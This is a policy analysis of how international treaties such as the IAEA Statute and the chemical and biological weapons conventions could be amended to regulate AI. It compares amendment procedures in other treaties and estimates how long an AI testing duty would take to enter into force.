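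Inspectors could already enter an AI developer's premises in one situation, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any party can request anywhere on another party's territory. The request must concern compliance with the Convention, for example a suspicion that the company is helping a government design nerve agents. It could not concern the general safety of the company's models. Inspectors also cannot start a challenge inspection themselves. In March 2026 the Director-General reminded governments, in connection with alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, that the Secretariat has "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations (OPCW, 2026). No party appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection.

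Extending challenge inspections to AI safety is one of the few changes that would clearly require a full amendment, because the simplified procedure for annex changes does not cover the rules for these inspections. States could instead agree on similar inspections in a separate treaty, but they would then need their own inspectors or an arrangement with the OPCW that its other members accepted.

States can write a treaty on computing clusters at any time, but whether they could ask the IAEA to check compliance depends on how broadly its members read the word "arrangement" in Article III of the Statute. A treaty about AI in nuclear weapons programmes would have a fair chance of qualifying. A treaty about AI in general would probably require the members to amend the Statute first, though its sponsors could avoid that by setting up a new agency. Draft AI treaties do this and include their own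 rules for later updates.

### AI as a tool for checking compliance

Much of what officials say about AI and these treaties concerns using AI to verify compliance rather than regulating it. An organisation that buys software to read its files faster does not impose a duty on its members by doing so. Most of the OPCW experts' 16 recommendations either concern such uses of AI or deal with training and contacts with industry.

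For instance, the experts want the Secretariat to build a system that turns the parties' declarations, old and new, into searchable data. The software would translate the declarations and extract the relevant figures, and staff would review each record before it became final. Other programs could look for inconsistencies between declarations, identify chemicals from sensor readings, or simulate a chemical plant for inspectors to practise in. The experts also recommended a secure chatbot, cut off from outside networks, that would give inspectors technical information as they work.

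The OPCW needs no amendment, or even an annex change, to use better software on information it already has the right to examine. The Confidentiality Annex still applies to whatever the software processes, and the inspectors gain no new rights. If a program finds something odd in a declaration, the OPCW can ask the state to explain, and the state has the same duty to answer as if a clerk had found it.

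The distinction became important in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the declaration unexpected. The United States had opposed negotiating inspections since it rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

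The announcement contained almost no detail. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-time observer of the Convention's meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the topic and that the White House published no plan. When the Convention's Working Group met in December, the American delegation did not submit a working paper and instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke alongside officials from three other departments.

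DiNanno said AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect outbreaks early, trace the source of an attack, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He also said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification at the end of his speech, where he called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. The officials avoided a question about how anyone would establish that an AI system was reliable enough for the task.

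Most of the items on DiNanno's list require neither an amendment nor a protocol, since governments can do them at home or offer them to others. But an AI system that checks whether countries are complying needs information about what they are doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplies declarations and inspection reports, while the Biological Weapons Convention has only incomplete yearly reports. The system could also search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, which are available without anyone's consent. This might reveal a careless programme, but it would not get anyone into a laboratory, and a government under suspicion could dismiss the result as the product of another country's software. If the United States wants a system supported by information and access that countries are bound to provide, it will have to return to the protocol or amendment that it has resisted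 for a quarter of a century.

### What governments and others have asked for

Since 2023, the IAEA has been the most popular model for an international AI body. In May of that year, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. They were all asking for a new organisation like the IAEA, and did not suggest amending the IAEA's Statute or making its inspectors responsible for AI.

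Governments have so far created something much weaker. Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI, whose final report in 2024 did not recommend an agency but left open the possibility of an institution with powers to monitor and verify if the risks grew. The body also proposed a scientific panel. According to the United Nations Information Center, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February for three years. The panel will publish a yearly assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. It cannot inspect anything, and states did not need to amend a treaty to set it up.

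The OPCW has done more work on AI than the Biological Weapons Convention's small secretariat could. Its scientific advisers have followed the subject for over a decade, and in October 2024 it held a conference on AI in Morocco with 190 participants. An expert group of 15 members from 14 countries followed, and reported that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI" (OPCW, 2026). The group thought the OPCW could still contribute, for example by helping to write certification standards and by drawing up a list of warning signs. These might include unusual patterns of questions to a chemistry tool, or sensitive requests from users who hide their identity. The group did not recommend amending the Chemical Weapons Convention.

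Governments responded politely when the OPCW's Executive Council discussed the report in March 2026. Attas (2026), speaking for the European Union, welcomed the findings and asked for continuous monitoring by experts. Korczynski (2026), speaking for Germany, praised the "well-balanced recommendations" and the creation of a post for an AI adviser, and hoped that the Secretariat would take concrete steps. India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations, asked for consultations among the parties, and wanted to know what the recommendations would cost and how they would affect the Secretariat's priorities. It recommended the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared AI resources that several parties had endorsed at a summit in India the month before, and stressed that it was voluntary and non-binding.

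These statements were mainly about what the Secretariat should do with AI, and none of the three governments or groups proposed an obligation for states. At the time, the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted the report, and the Director-General had not endorsed it. South Korea had spoken in similar terms at the parties' annual conference in November 2025, where its statement, *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), called AI an enabling tool for peaceful chemistry and verification but stressed its "dual nature".

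A coalition of civil society groups at the same conference wanted more. In *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) urged the parties on the coalition's behalf to develop international norms on permissible uses of AI in chemical industries, arguing that the risks were advancing faster than existing oversight could adapt. They did not say whether these norms should be a code of conduct, a treaty or something in between. The parties could adopt a voluntary code by an ordinary decision, but binding limits on how companies use AI would raise the same legal questions as the duties in the table.

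Discussion of AI under the Biological Weapons Convention has mostly been about getting better scientific advice. In February 2024 the IAP, a network of the world's science academies, held a trial meeting of a possible advisory body in Trieste. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, were given AI as their test subject and concluded that the Convention needed a continuous review of developments in the field. The Working Group has since been negotiating a permanent advisory body. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August the delegates made progress on how often the body would report. Such a body could warn the parties that a new type of AI model makes weapons easier to produce, but the parties would still have to decide how to respond.

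The Working Group's disputes over trade could also extend to AI. According to NTI, some delegations want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to restrict transfers that could help someone make weapons. Poorer countries want powerful AI tools for biology, but these tools could also help a weapons maker. A government that proposed limits on them would therefore face the existing dispute over export controls before any debate about AI itself.

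On 7 December 2026, Guterres warned the Working Group that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, Hürriyet Daily News reported. But the text the delegates were considering would not require any state to regulate AI developers.

Others doubt that a near-universal treaty is the right place to start. Lewis argues that an agreement on AI and biological weapons requires the main powers to share a perception of the danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China and Russia do not now seem willing to discuss it seriously. He thinks each additional participant makes a deal harder, and he would keep the first talks out of the United Nations. On this view, it is too early to ask which treaty to amend. But a small group that reached agreement would still have to choose a legal form for it. A separate treaty would suit its members better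 than any of the three amendment clauses, which all require the support of dozens of states outside the group.

No government appears to have formally proposed an amendment on AI to any of the three treaties. It is hard to be certain about the Biological Weapons Convention, because a party can propose an amendment by writing to the depositaries or the other parties, and a recent letter might not be public. A proposal to amend either of the other treaties would have gone to every member through the head of the organisation. In the OPCW's case, such a proposal seems unlikely given the statements of March 2026, in which India asked for consultations about recommendations that would change only how the Secretariat works.

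## Why do some other treaties change faster?

A government that wants to add an AI duty to the IAEA Statute or either weapons convention faces a veto or a long wait for acceptances. Parties to some other treaties change binding rules within a year or two. Those treaties differ from these three mainly in how they treat governments that do nothing, and their fast procedures work best for changes that few governments mind.

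### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has tried both slow and fast amendment rules on the same kind of subject. Under its early conventions, an amendment took effect only after a fixed share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted it. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 governments gave up waiting for acceptances and put the changes into a new convention.

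The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. An amendment counts as accepted two years after governments receive it, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The International Maritime Organization's safety committee can shorten the period to a minimum of one year. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

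A government can still stay out of a change by objecting in time. SOLAS exempts objectors from annex amendments, and an amendment to its articles binds only the governments that accept it, according to the text in the legal database i-law. But objecting often gains a government little. Under MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, ports must not treat the ships of non-parties more favourably than others. An objector's ships may therefore have to meet the new standard at foreign ports.

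The IMO's constitution has no tacit procedure. Like the IAEA Statute, it requires two thirds of all members to accept an amendment, which then binds every member. At the IMO, the amendment takes effect twelve months after that threshold is reached. A 1991 amendment that gave one of the IMO's committees a permanent place in the constitution took 17 years to enter into force, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Based on the dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, a 1993 amendment that enlarged the IMO's Council from 32 seats to 40 took nine years. In 2021 members agreed to enlarge the Council again, to 52 seats, and i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81* lists that amendment as not yet in force.

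Mostly the same governments take under two years to change the rules on lifeboats but about a decade to add seats to a council. The amendment rule probably explains the difference, since technical safety amendments also failed while they needed two thirds of the parties to act. The burden of the change cannot explain it, because the lifeboat rules cost shipowners money and the seats cost almost nothing.

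### The carbon charge that went too far

The IMO's members recently found a limit to what they can change through the tacit procedure. In April 2025 they approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a standard for marine fuels with a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. They planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL, and it would enter into force 16 months later unless enough governments objected to block it.

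The framework was much larger than the usual MARPOL amendment. Ships that exceeded their emission limits would have had to buy units from a new fund, and BIMCO, an association of shipowners, expected the fund to collect very large sums. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) reports that several governments doubted whether MARPOL could include such a charge. The IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties decided to include one.

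At the October meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Governments would then have had to accept the framework individually before it took effect. The text also contained fixed dates based on the 16-month period, and BIMCO warned that the change might have made some requirements apply from a date before they became law.

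The committee adjourned for a year without voting on which procedure to use. The vote to adjourn was 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. The American government had already called the framework a "global carbon tax on Americans".

The matter was still unsettled after the year's delay. On 30 November, Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now believed any mandatory contribution fell outside the relevant annex. The committee finished on 4 December without voting on the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that members agreed only on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under that outline, the rules would enter into force in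 2029, two years later than first planned.

Tacit acceptance reduces what a government has to do after the vote, but a majority still has to want to hold the vote. Governments also have to trust that nobody will use tacit acceptance for changes they would normally take to parliament. Opponents of the framework could win a dispute over procedure more easily than one over the framework itself, because they needed only enough governments that were uneasy, for whatever reason, about deciding that week.

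### Two procedures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one procedure for tightening existing limits and another for adding new subjects.

Parties to the *Montreal Protocol* tighten its limits through what the treaty calls adjustments. For example, they can change the date by which countries must stop making a listed chemical, or the figure for how much damage it does. The secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try for consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of those voting can decide, if they include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It enters into force six months after the depositary sends it out, unless the parties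 choose another date, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The first adjustments show how much the parties can change this way. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases. In London on 29 June 1990, they agreed instead to phase them out completely by 2000. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1992, 1995 and 1997, and the parties have made others since.

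The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a chemical that the treaty does not already control. They need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The same London meeting adopted an amendment to cover several more chemicals, and it entered into force in August 1992, about 17 months after the adjustments did.

The parties adopted the best-known amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It covers HFCs, gases that makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had begun using in place of CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate, so the amendment extended an ozone treaty to a new subject. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, little more than two years after its adoption.

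The amendment's text made this possible by requiring only 20 ratifications. The default rule in the Protocol's parent treaty would have required two thirds of the parties, or about 130, twice the roughly 65 that had ratified by the start of 2019. The low threshold let willing states start without waiting for the others, most of which joined later. By 7 November 2025, 169 parties had joined, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17*. The Dutch government's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* records ratifications by Mauritania, Azerbaijan and Malta in the remaining weeks of the year.

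Governments also had material reasons to ratify. Since 1990 richer countries have paid into a fund that covers developing countries' costs of complying with the Protocol. From 2033 parties to the Kigali Amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not joined it, so a country that stays out risks losing suppliers and customers. In the United States, chemical companies that made the replacement gases supported ratification, and the Senate consented in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. A larger IAEA Board would offer few senators a similar benefit.

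The Kigali Amendment also extended the faster procedure to cover more figures. The text published by the Government of Canada adds the chemicals' global warming potentials to the figures that parties may adjust. States had to ratify the amendment once, and the parties can now update those numbers by vote.

### Health rules that bind unless a state opts out

The International Health Regulations require governments to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO). Under Article 21 of the WHO's constitution, its assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or file reservations by a deadline. Unlike in shipping, no number of objections defeats the whole change.

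The latest amendments began with a package that the United States proposed in January 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed gaps in the Regulations. That May, governments could agree only to shorten the timetable for future amendments. They would take effect 12 months after the Director-General notified states of them, instead of 24, and states would have ten months to reject them, instead of 18. Governments then submitted more than 300 proposals and adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. These amendments create a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations.

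The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations entered into force on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after the World Health Assembly adopted them. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, points out that the Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted in May 2025, must instead wait for ratifications.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, which was already leaving the WHO. On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the rejection protected American sovereignty, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. Argentina, Israel and Italy also seem to have had political objections.

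The other seven were Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. They rejected the amendments because their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first, and they intend to withdraw the rejections once that is done. Germany had the same difficulty in 2004 with the 90-day limit on the Libyan annex change. Governments had chosen the shorter timetable to make the Regulations more responsive, but it led some supporters of the amendments to formally reject them.

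Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter timetable but not the 2024 amendments, so the amendments took effect for them a year later, in September 2026. During that year, different states were following different versions of the Regulations. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the states that rejected the amendments will not have accepted that category of alert. Still, the procedure brought new duties into force for more than nine tenths of the parties in a little over a year. No amendment to the IAEA Statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention has come close to that.

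### Eleven years to protect nuclear material

The amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a closer parallel to an AI duty, because it placed costly new obligations on governments. The original convention mainly covered nuclear material in international transport. In July 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to nuclear plants and to material that a country uses, stores or moves at home. According to the IAEA, the amendment also requires states to criminalize smuggling nuclear material and sabotaging nuclear plants, and to cooperate in recovering stolen material.

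The amendment could enter into force only after two thirds of the parties had ratified it. The convention had 152 parties when Nicaragua became the 102nd to ratify, on 8 April 2016, and the amendment took effect a month later. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) quotes Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, as saying, "It has taken us nearly 11 years to get here."

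The amendment binds only the states that have ratified it, but it was still slow to take effect because it needed 102 ratifications. Until it had them, a state that had already passed its laws against sabotage gained nothing legally. The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications.

Persistent pressure seems to have brought the amendment into force. Amano's staff campaigned for it, especially in the last few years, and leaders at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 urged one another to ratify. The last summit ended a week before Nicaragua's ratification. The 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's Board is six years older, but nobody has held summits to promote it, and it remains stalled.

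The case also weakens the idea that real duties stop states from accepting amendments. More than 100 governments changed their criminal law and their rules on guarding nuclear plants while the IAEA's two-year budget amendment, which requires nothing of them, remained pending in the same foreign ministries. Governments may take longer to accept an amendment that imposes a hard duty, but the duty gives them a reason to consider it.

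### Housekeeping and new obligations at the FAO

Under Article XX of the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an amendment that creates no new obligations for members takes effect as soon as the FAO's conference adopts it, unless the conference decides otherwise. An amendment that does create new obligations needs acceptance by two thirds of the members, and even then it binds only those that have accepted it. Similarly, under the constitution of the International Refugee Organization, a UN agency of the late 1940s, new obligations bound a member only after that member had accepted them (text reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past).

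The IAEA Statute makes no such distinction. If it had the FAO's rule, the Agency could have started budgeting for two years at a time in 1999, and the Board's expansion would have needed only the area list to take effect. Two thirds of the members would still have had to accept a duty to report large computing clusters, but the duty would have bound only those that accepted it. Under the actual Statute, the budget change and the reporting duty need the same number of acceptances, and the duty would then bind every member.

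The Statute's rule is therefore unusually slow for administrative changes and severe for new duties. The FAO's rule also has drawbacks. Members have to agree on what counts as a new obligation, and when new duties bind only some members, the organisation has to keep track of who owes what.

### What each procedure costs

| Procedure | What brings a change into force | Example | Time from adoption | Main cost |
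|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | A vote, then six months' notice | Phase-out of CFCs, 1990 | About 8 months | Binds states that voted against it |
| Health Regulations | The end of a fixed period | Amendments of 2024 | Less than 16 months | States that opt out keep the old rules |
| Tacit acceptance | Too few objections by a fixed date | Technical rules for ships | Usually 18 to 24 months | Binds governments that never considered the change |
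| Montreal Protocol amendment | 20 ratifications | Kigali, 2016 | About 2 years 3 months | Starts with few states bound |
| IMO constitution | Acceptance by two thirds, then a year | Larger Council, 1993 | 9 years | Slow, and binds members that never accepted |
| Nuclear material convention | Ratification by two thirds | Amendment of 2005 | Almost 11 years | Slow, and binds only those that ratify |

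Every fast procedure in the table lets a change take effect either without a separate act of consent from each government or before most governments have accepted it. The Montreal Protocol uses the first method to change its limits and the second to add new subjects.

The procedures explain only part of the difference, because governments reserve the fast ones for narrow, technical matters, which would meet less resistance under any rule. The failed SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973 are the best evidence that procedure itself matters, since they were technical too. The Net-Zero Framework is good evidence that a fast procedure isn't enough. A fixed, low threshold may be the most useful feature for a contested subject, because it works even if other states object, but it helps only if a small group of states can achieve something by going first. Twenty countries that stop using HFCs reduce warming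 whatever the rest do, whereas limits on AI developers in twenty countries might mostly help developers elsewhere.

Money and trade can change that calculation. The Montreal Protocol's fund made joining cheaper, and its trade rules made staying out more expensive.

### Update rules in draft AI treaties

People drafting treaties on AI have mostly assumed that ordinary amendment would be too slow. Many drafts limit the amount of computation a developer can use for training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. If lowering a limit took 16 months, the old limit would by the end allow models that would have needed about 2.5 times as much computation at the start.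 If it took as long as the nuclear material amendment, they would have needed about 1,800 times as much.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and around two years to reach 10²⁴.

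A technical body would keep these numbers up to date. If waiting would pose a security risk, its Director-General could change the training limits, the size of the chip groups, or even the boundaries of forbidden research, with immediate effect. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto a change. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because fewer governments can agree more quickly.

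Two governments could alter the limits that bind every other party without asking them. The other parties would have less protection than under the Montreal Protocol, which gives them a vote and six months' notice. The power to redefine forbidden research is also harder to defend than the power to change numerical limits. Lowering a number resembles an adjustment under the Protocol, but redrawing the boundary of forbidden research could make a scientist's work illegal overnight, on the authority of an official whom no parliament appointed. In practice, though, the vetoes might be the greater weakness. If the Director-General lowered a limit after an alarming discovery, the country whose companies it hurt most could restore the old limit within a month.

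A version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the power differently. Its Article XIV would let a majority of the Executive Council approve changes to definitions and methods, but changing an article's purpose or the voting rules would need an amendment that every party accepts. Much of the procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the 90-day silence rule for changes that the Council recommends. But the AI draft doesn't clearly confine that rule to technical matters, so a state that missed the deadline might be taken to have agreed to a change in the main text.

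American courts may limit such delegation. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for a pesticide. The judges thought that treating decisions made after ratification as binding domestic law would raise serious constitutional questions, because Congress would in effect have handed lawmaking to an international body. The ruling did not concern adjustments, which the Protocol expressly makes binding. But a treaty that let officials change what American companies may do would probably face the same challenge, and its drafters would need Congress to write the delegated power into national law.

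Others would build the treaty in stages. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses framework conventions, which set out general aims and leave the details to later protocols. It cites a recommendation by Maas and Villalobos to list the likely protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them, so that the framework does not remain too vague to matter. Another proposal it describes lists nine protocols. This approach answers the objection about consent, because each state can decide whether to join each protocol. The drawback is that each protocol needs its own ratifications, and a timetable does not guarantee that governments will agree. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, tried to negotiate a protocol and failed.

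Loosening a limit raises a different problem, because some governments and companies will profit from deciding that the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines who should decide. One option is to require a council of experts to approve any increase in the limit. Finke objects that governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, for instance by worrying more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control, or might be more or less cautious overall. Governments would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join the agreement.

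A fixed expiry date would avoid handing the decision to experts, but developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last months preparing to race. Finke recommends combining the two ideas. The limits would hold for a fixed period, and a new organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. Because governments would be joining before those conditions were written, Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre, and the notice would give the other states a chance to respond before a rival outside the treaty caught up.

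## How well does this record predict what would happen to an AI amendment?

An AI amendment to any of the three treaties would probably stall if a government proposed it today, judging by past amendments and the present politics of AI. The record is a much poorer guide to what would happen if the United States and China both wanted the amendment, because nobody has tried to add a new subject to any of these treaties.

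Suppose the amendment contains one duty. Each state must make sure that developers on its territory test their most capable AI models before release, to find out whether the models could help someone build a weapon, and must report the results. Sponsors might choose an amendment over an agreed reading of the existing text because an amendment could settle the details of the tests.

### Where governments stand on binding rules

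The US government repeatedly rejected international control of AI in 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

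In the same speech Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In 2025 he had offered an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials could therefore argue that a narrow duty against biological weapons is not global regulation, but none appears to have done so.

China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In October, China published a plan called the Xiong'an Vision. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes the plan as calling for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. But a government can want AI regulated through the UN without wanting a testing duty. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and a compulsory test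 could delay or stop a release.

Russia's position depends on the kind of AI. In 2026 it introduced a UN resolution on governing civilian AI, but it was among the strongest opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Developing countries do not have a single position on compulsory testing. Many mainly want a bigger role in making the rules. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly developing countries, were not represented in any of seven AI governance initiatives. At the General Assembly in September, President Lula of Brazil called for AI regulation, but India stressed voluntary and non-binding cooperation when it discussed AI at the OPCW.

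The Russian-introduced resolution, which would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, gives a rough idea of how a vote might go. A General Assembly committee approved it on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected.

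This resolution would have failed under the IAEA's voting rule. It needed 91 votes, two thirds of the 136 countries voting yes or no, and fell 12 short. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment with the same support would have been 18 yes votes short and would have faced 57 vetoes. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the 57 may have objected to the sponsor or the choice of forum. The European Union, for example, regulates AI heavily at home, so it is unlikely to object to AI rules as such. Still, this resolution imposed no duties, and a testing duty would give governments more to object to.

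### Consensus in 2026

Governments also had trouble agreeing on subjects they have handled for decades. In May, diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the drafters had cut long passages on Iran to a single disputed paragraph, but the states still did not agree.

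The IAEA General Conference that September may have gone just as badly. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reports a statement by Russia's mission in Vienna that delegates agreed on none of the five customary resolutions that guide the Agency's work on matters such as safeguards, nuclear security and technical cooperation. Russia was a party to several of the disputes, and the IAEA does not appear to have confirmed its account.

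If the account is right, the 2026 conference differed sharply from the previous year's, which adopted resolutions on nuclear security and nuclear science, according to the IAEA (2025). Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports that, according to Egypt's foreign ministry, the 2026 conference did adopt an Egyptian resolution on safeguards in the Middle East. But members that cannot agree on instructions for the Agency's existing work are unlikely to agree on giving it a new field.

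The IAEA Board could still act by majority. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and joined Iran in a statement that the decision risked "politicizing" a technical matter. In the Security Council, where they have vetoes, Russia and China blocked an American-backed panel of experts on Iran sanctions, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. A majority could likewise outvote a great power on an AI amendment at the IAEA, but not under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

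### A testing duty at the IAEA

The IAEA version would require tests of AI systems for knowledge of nuclear weapons and add a function to Article III of the Statute. None of the great powers has shown interest in such an amendment, so the most likely sponsor is a group of middle-sized states. Two thirds of those voting could adopt it over American objections.

Developing countries would probably ask for something in return for an AI amendment, as they did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty enlarged the inspectors' job. The resentment behind such demands is older than that treaty. Mayhew quotes an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, they would produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation". If developing countries asked for more seats, the members would reopen the dispute that has blocked the Board's enlargement since 1999.

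After adoption, 61 governments could stop the amendment by doing nothing. The United States could not stop it alone, but it is the Agency's largest contributor, and a formal refusal by the Senate could end American participation. Sponsors would therefore probably wait for American support before calling a vote, rather than risk a large part of the inspection budget to impose a duty on AI developers.

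If that support came, and China's with it, acceptance would still take years. The ratification rates of two other amendments give a range. The Kigali Amendment, backed by money and trade rules, gained about 65 ratifications in its first two years and three months, roughly 29 a year. The amendment on protecting nuclear material gained 102 in almost eleven years, between nine and ten a year. At those rates, 122 acceptances would take between four and thirteen years. With another year or two to negotiate the text, the duty would bind all 182 members roughly 5 to 15 years after the proposal.

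### A testing duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention

European governments and Canada are plausible sponsors of an AI amendment, since they have led earlier efforts to update the Convention. They could probably find the 65 parties needed to call an Amendment Conference, because even the least popular of the recent decisions on Syria attracted 69 votes. The conference could meet within about a year.

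The amendment would fail at that conference under present American policy. The Senate's 1997 condition requires the US representative to vote, and this administration, whose term ends in January 2029, seems unlikely to vote yes. Russia and Iran might also vote no, since they objected when the majority gave the OPCW the job of identifying attackers.

If a later American government voted yes and no state voted no, the duty would still not take effect until the last of at least 97 legislatures, including the US Senate, had approved it. American presidents signed or supported the Chemical Weapons Convention itself, the Kigali Amendment and the US additional protocol with the IAEA. Even so, the United States took a little over four years to ratify the first, almost six to approve the second and more than ten to bring the third into force.

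At best, sponsors could therefore expect an AI amendment to take about five years from proposal to entry into force, and there is no sensible upper limit. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty similarly cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. If the AI amendment did enter into force, it would bind all 193 parties.

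### A testing duty under the Biological Weapons Convention

An AI amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention has the best legal prospects, because no state can veto it. Kazakhstan has already proposed a new agency to support the Convention, and either Kazakhstan or a European government could propose the amendment. At the two rates used above, 95 acceptances would take about three to ten years. If states need another year or two to agree on the wording, the amendment could enter into force 4 to 12 years after it is proposed.

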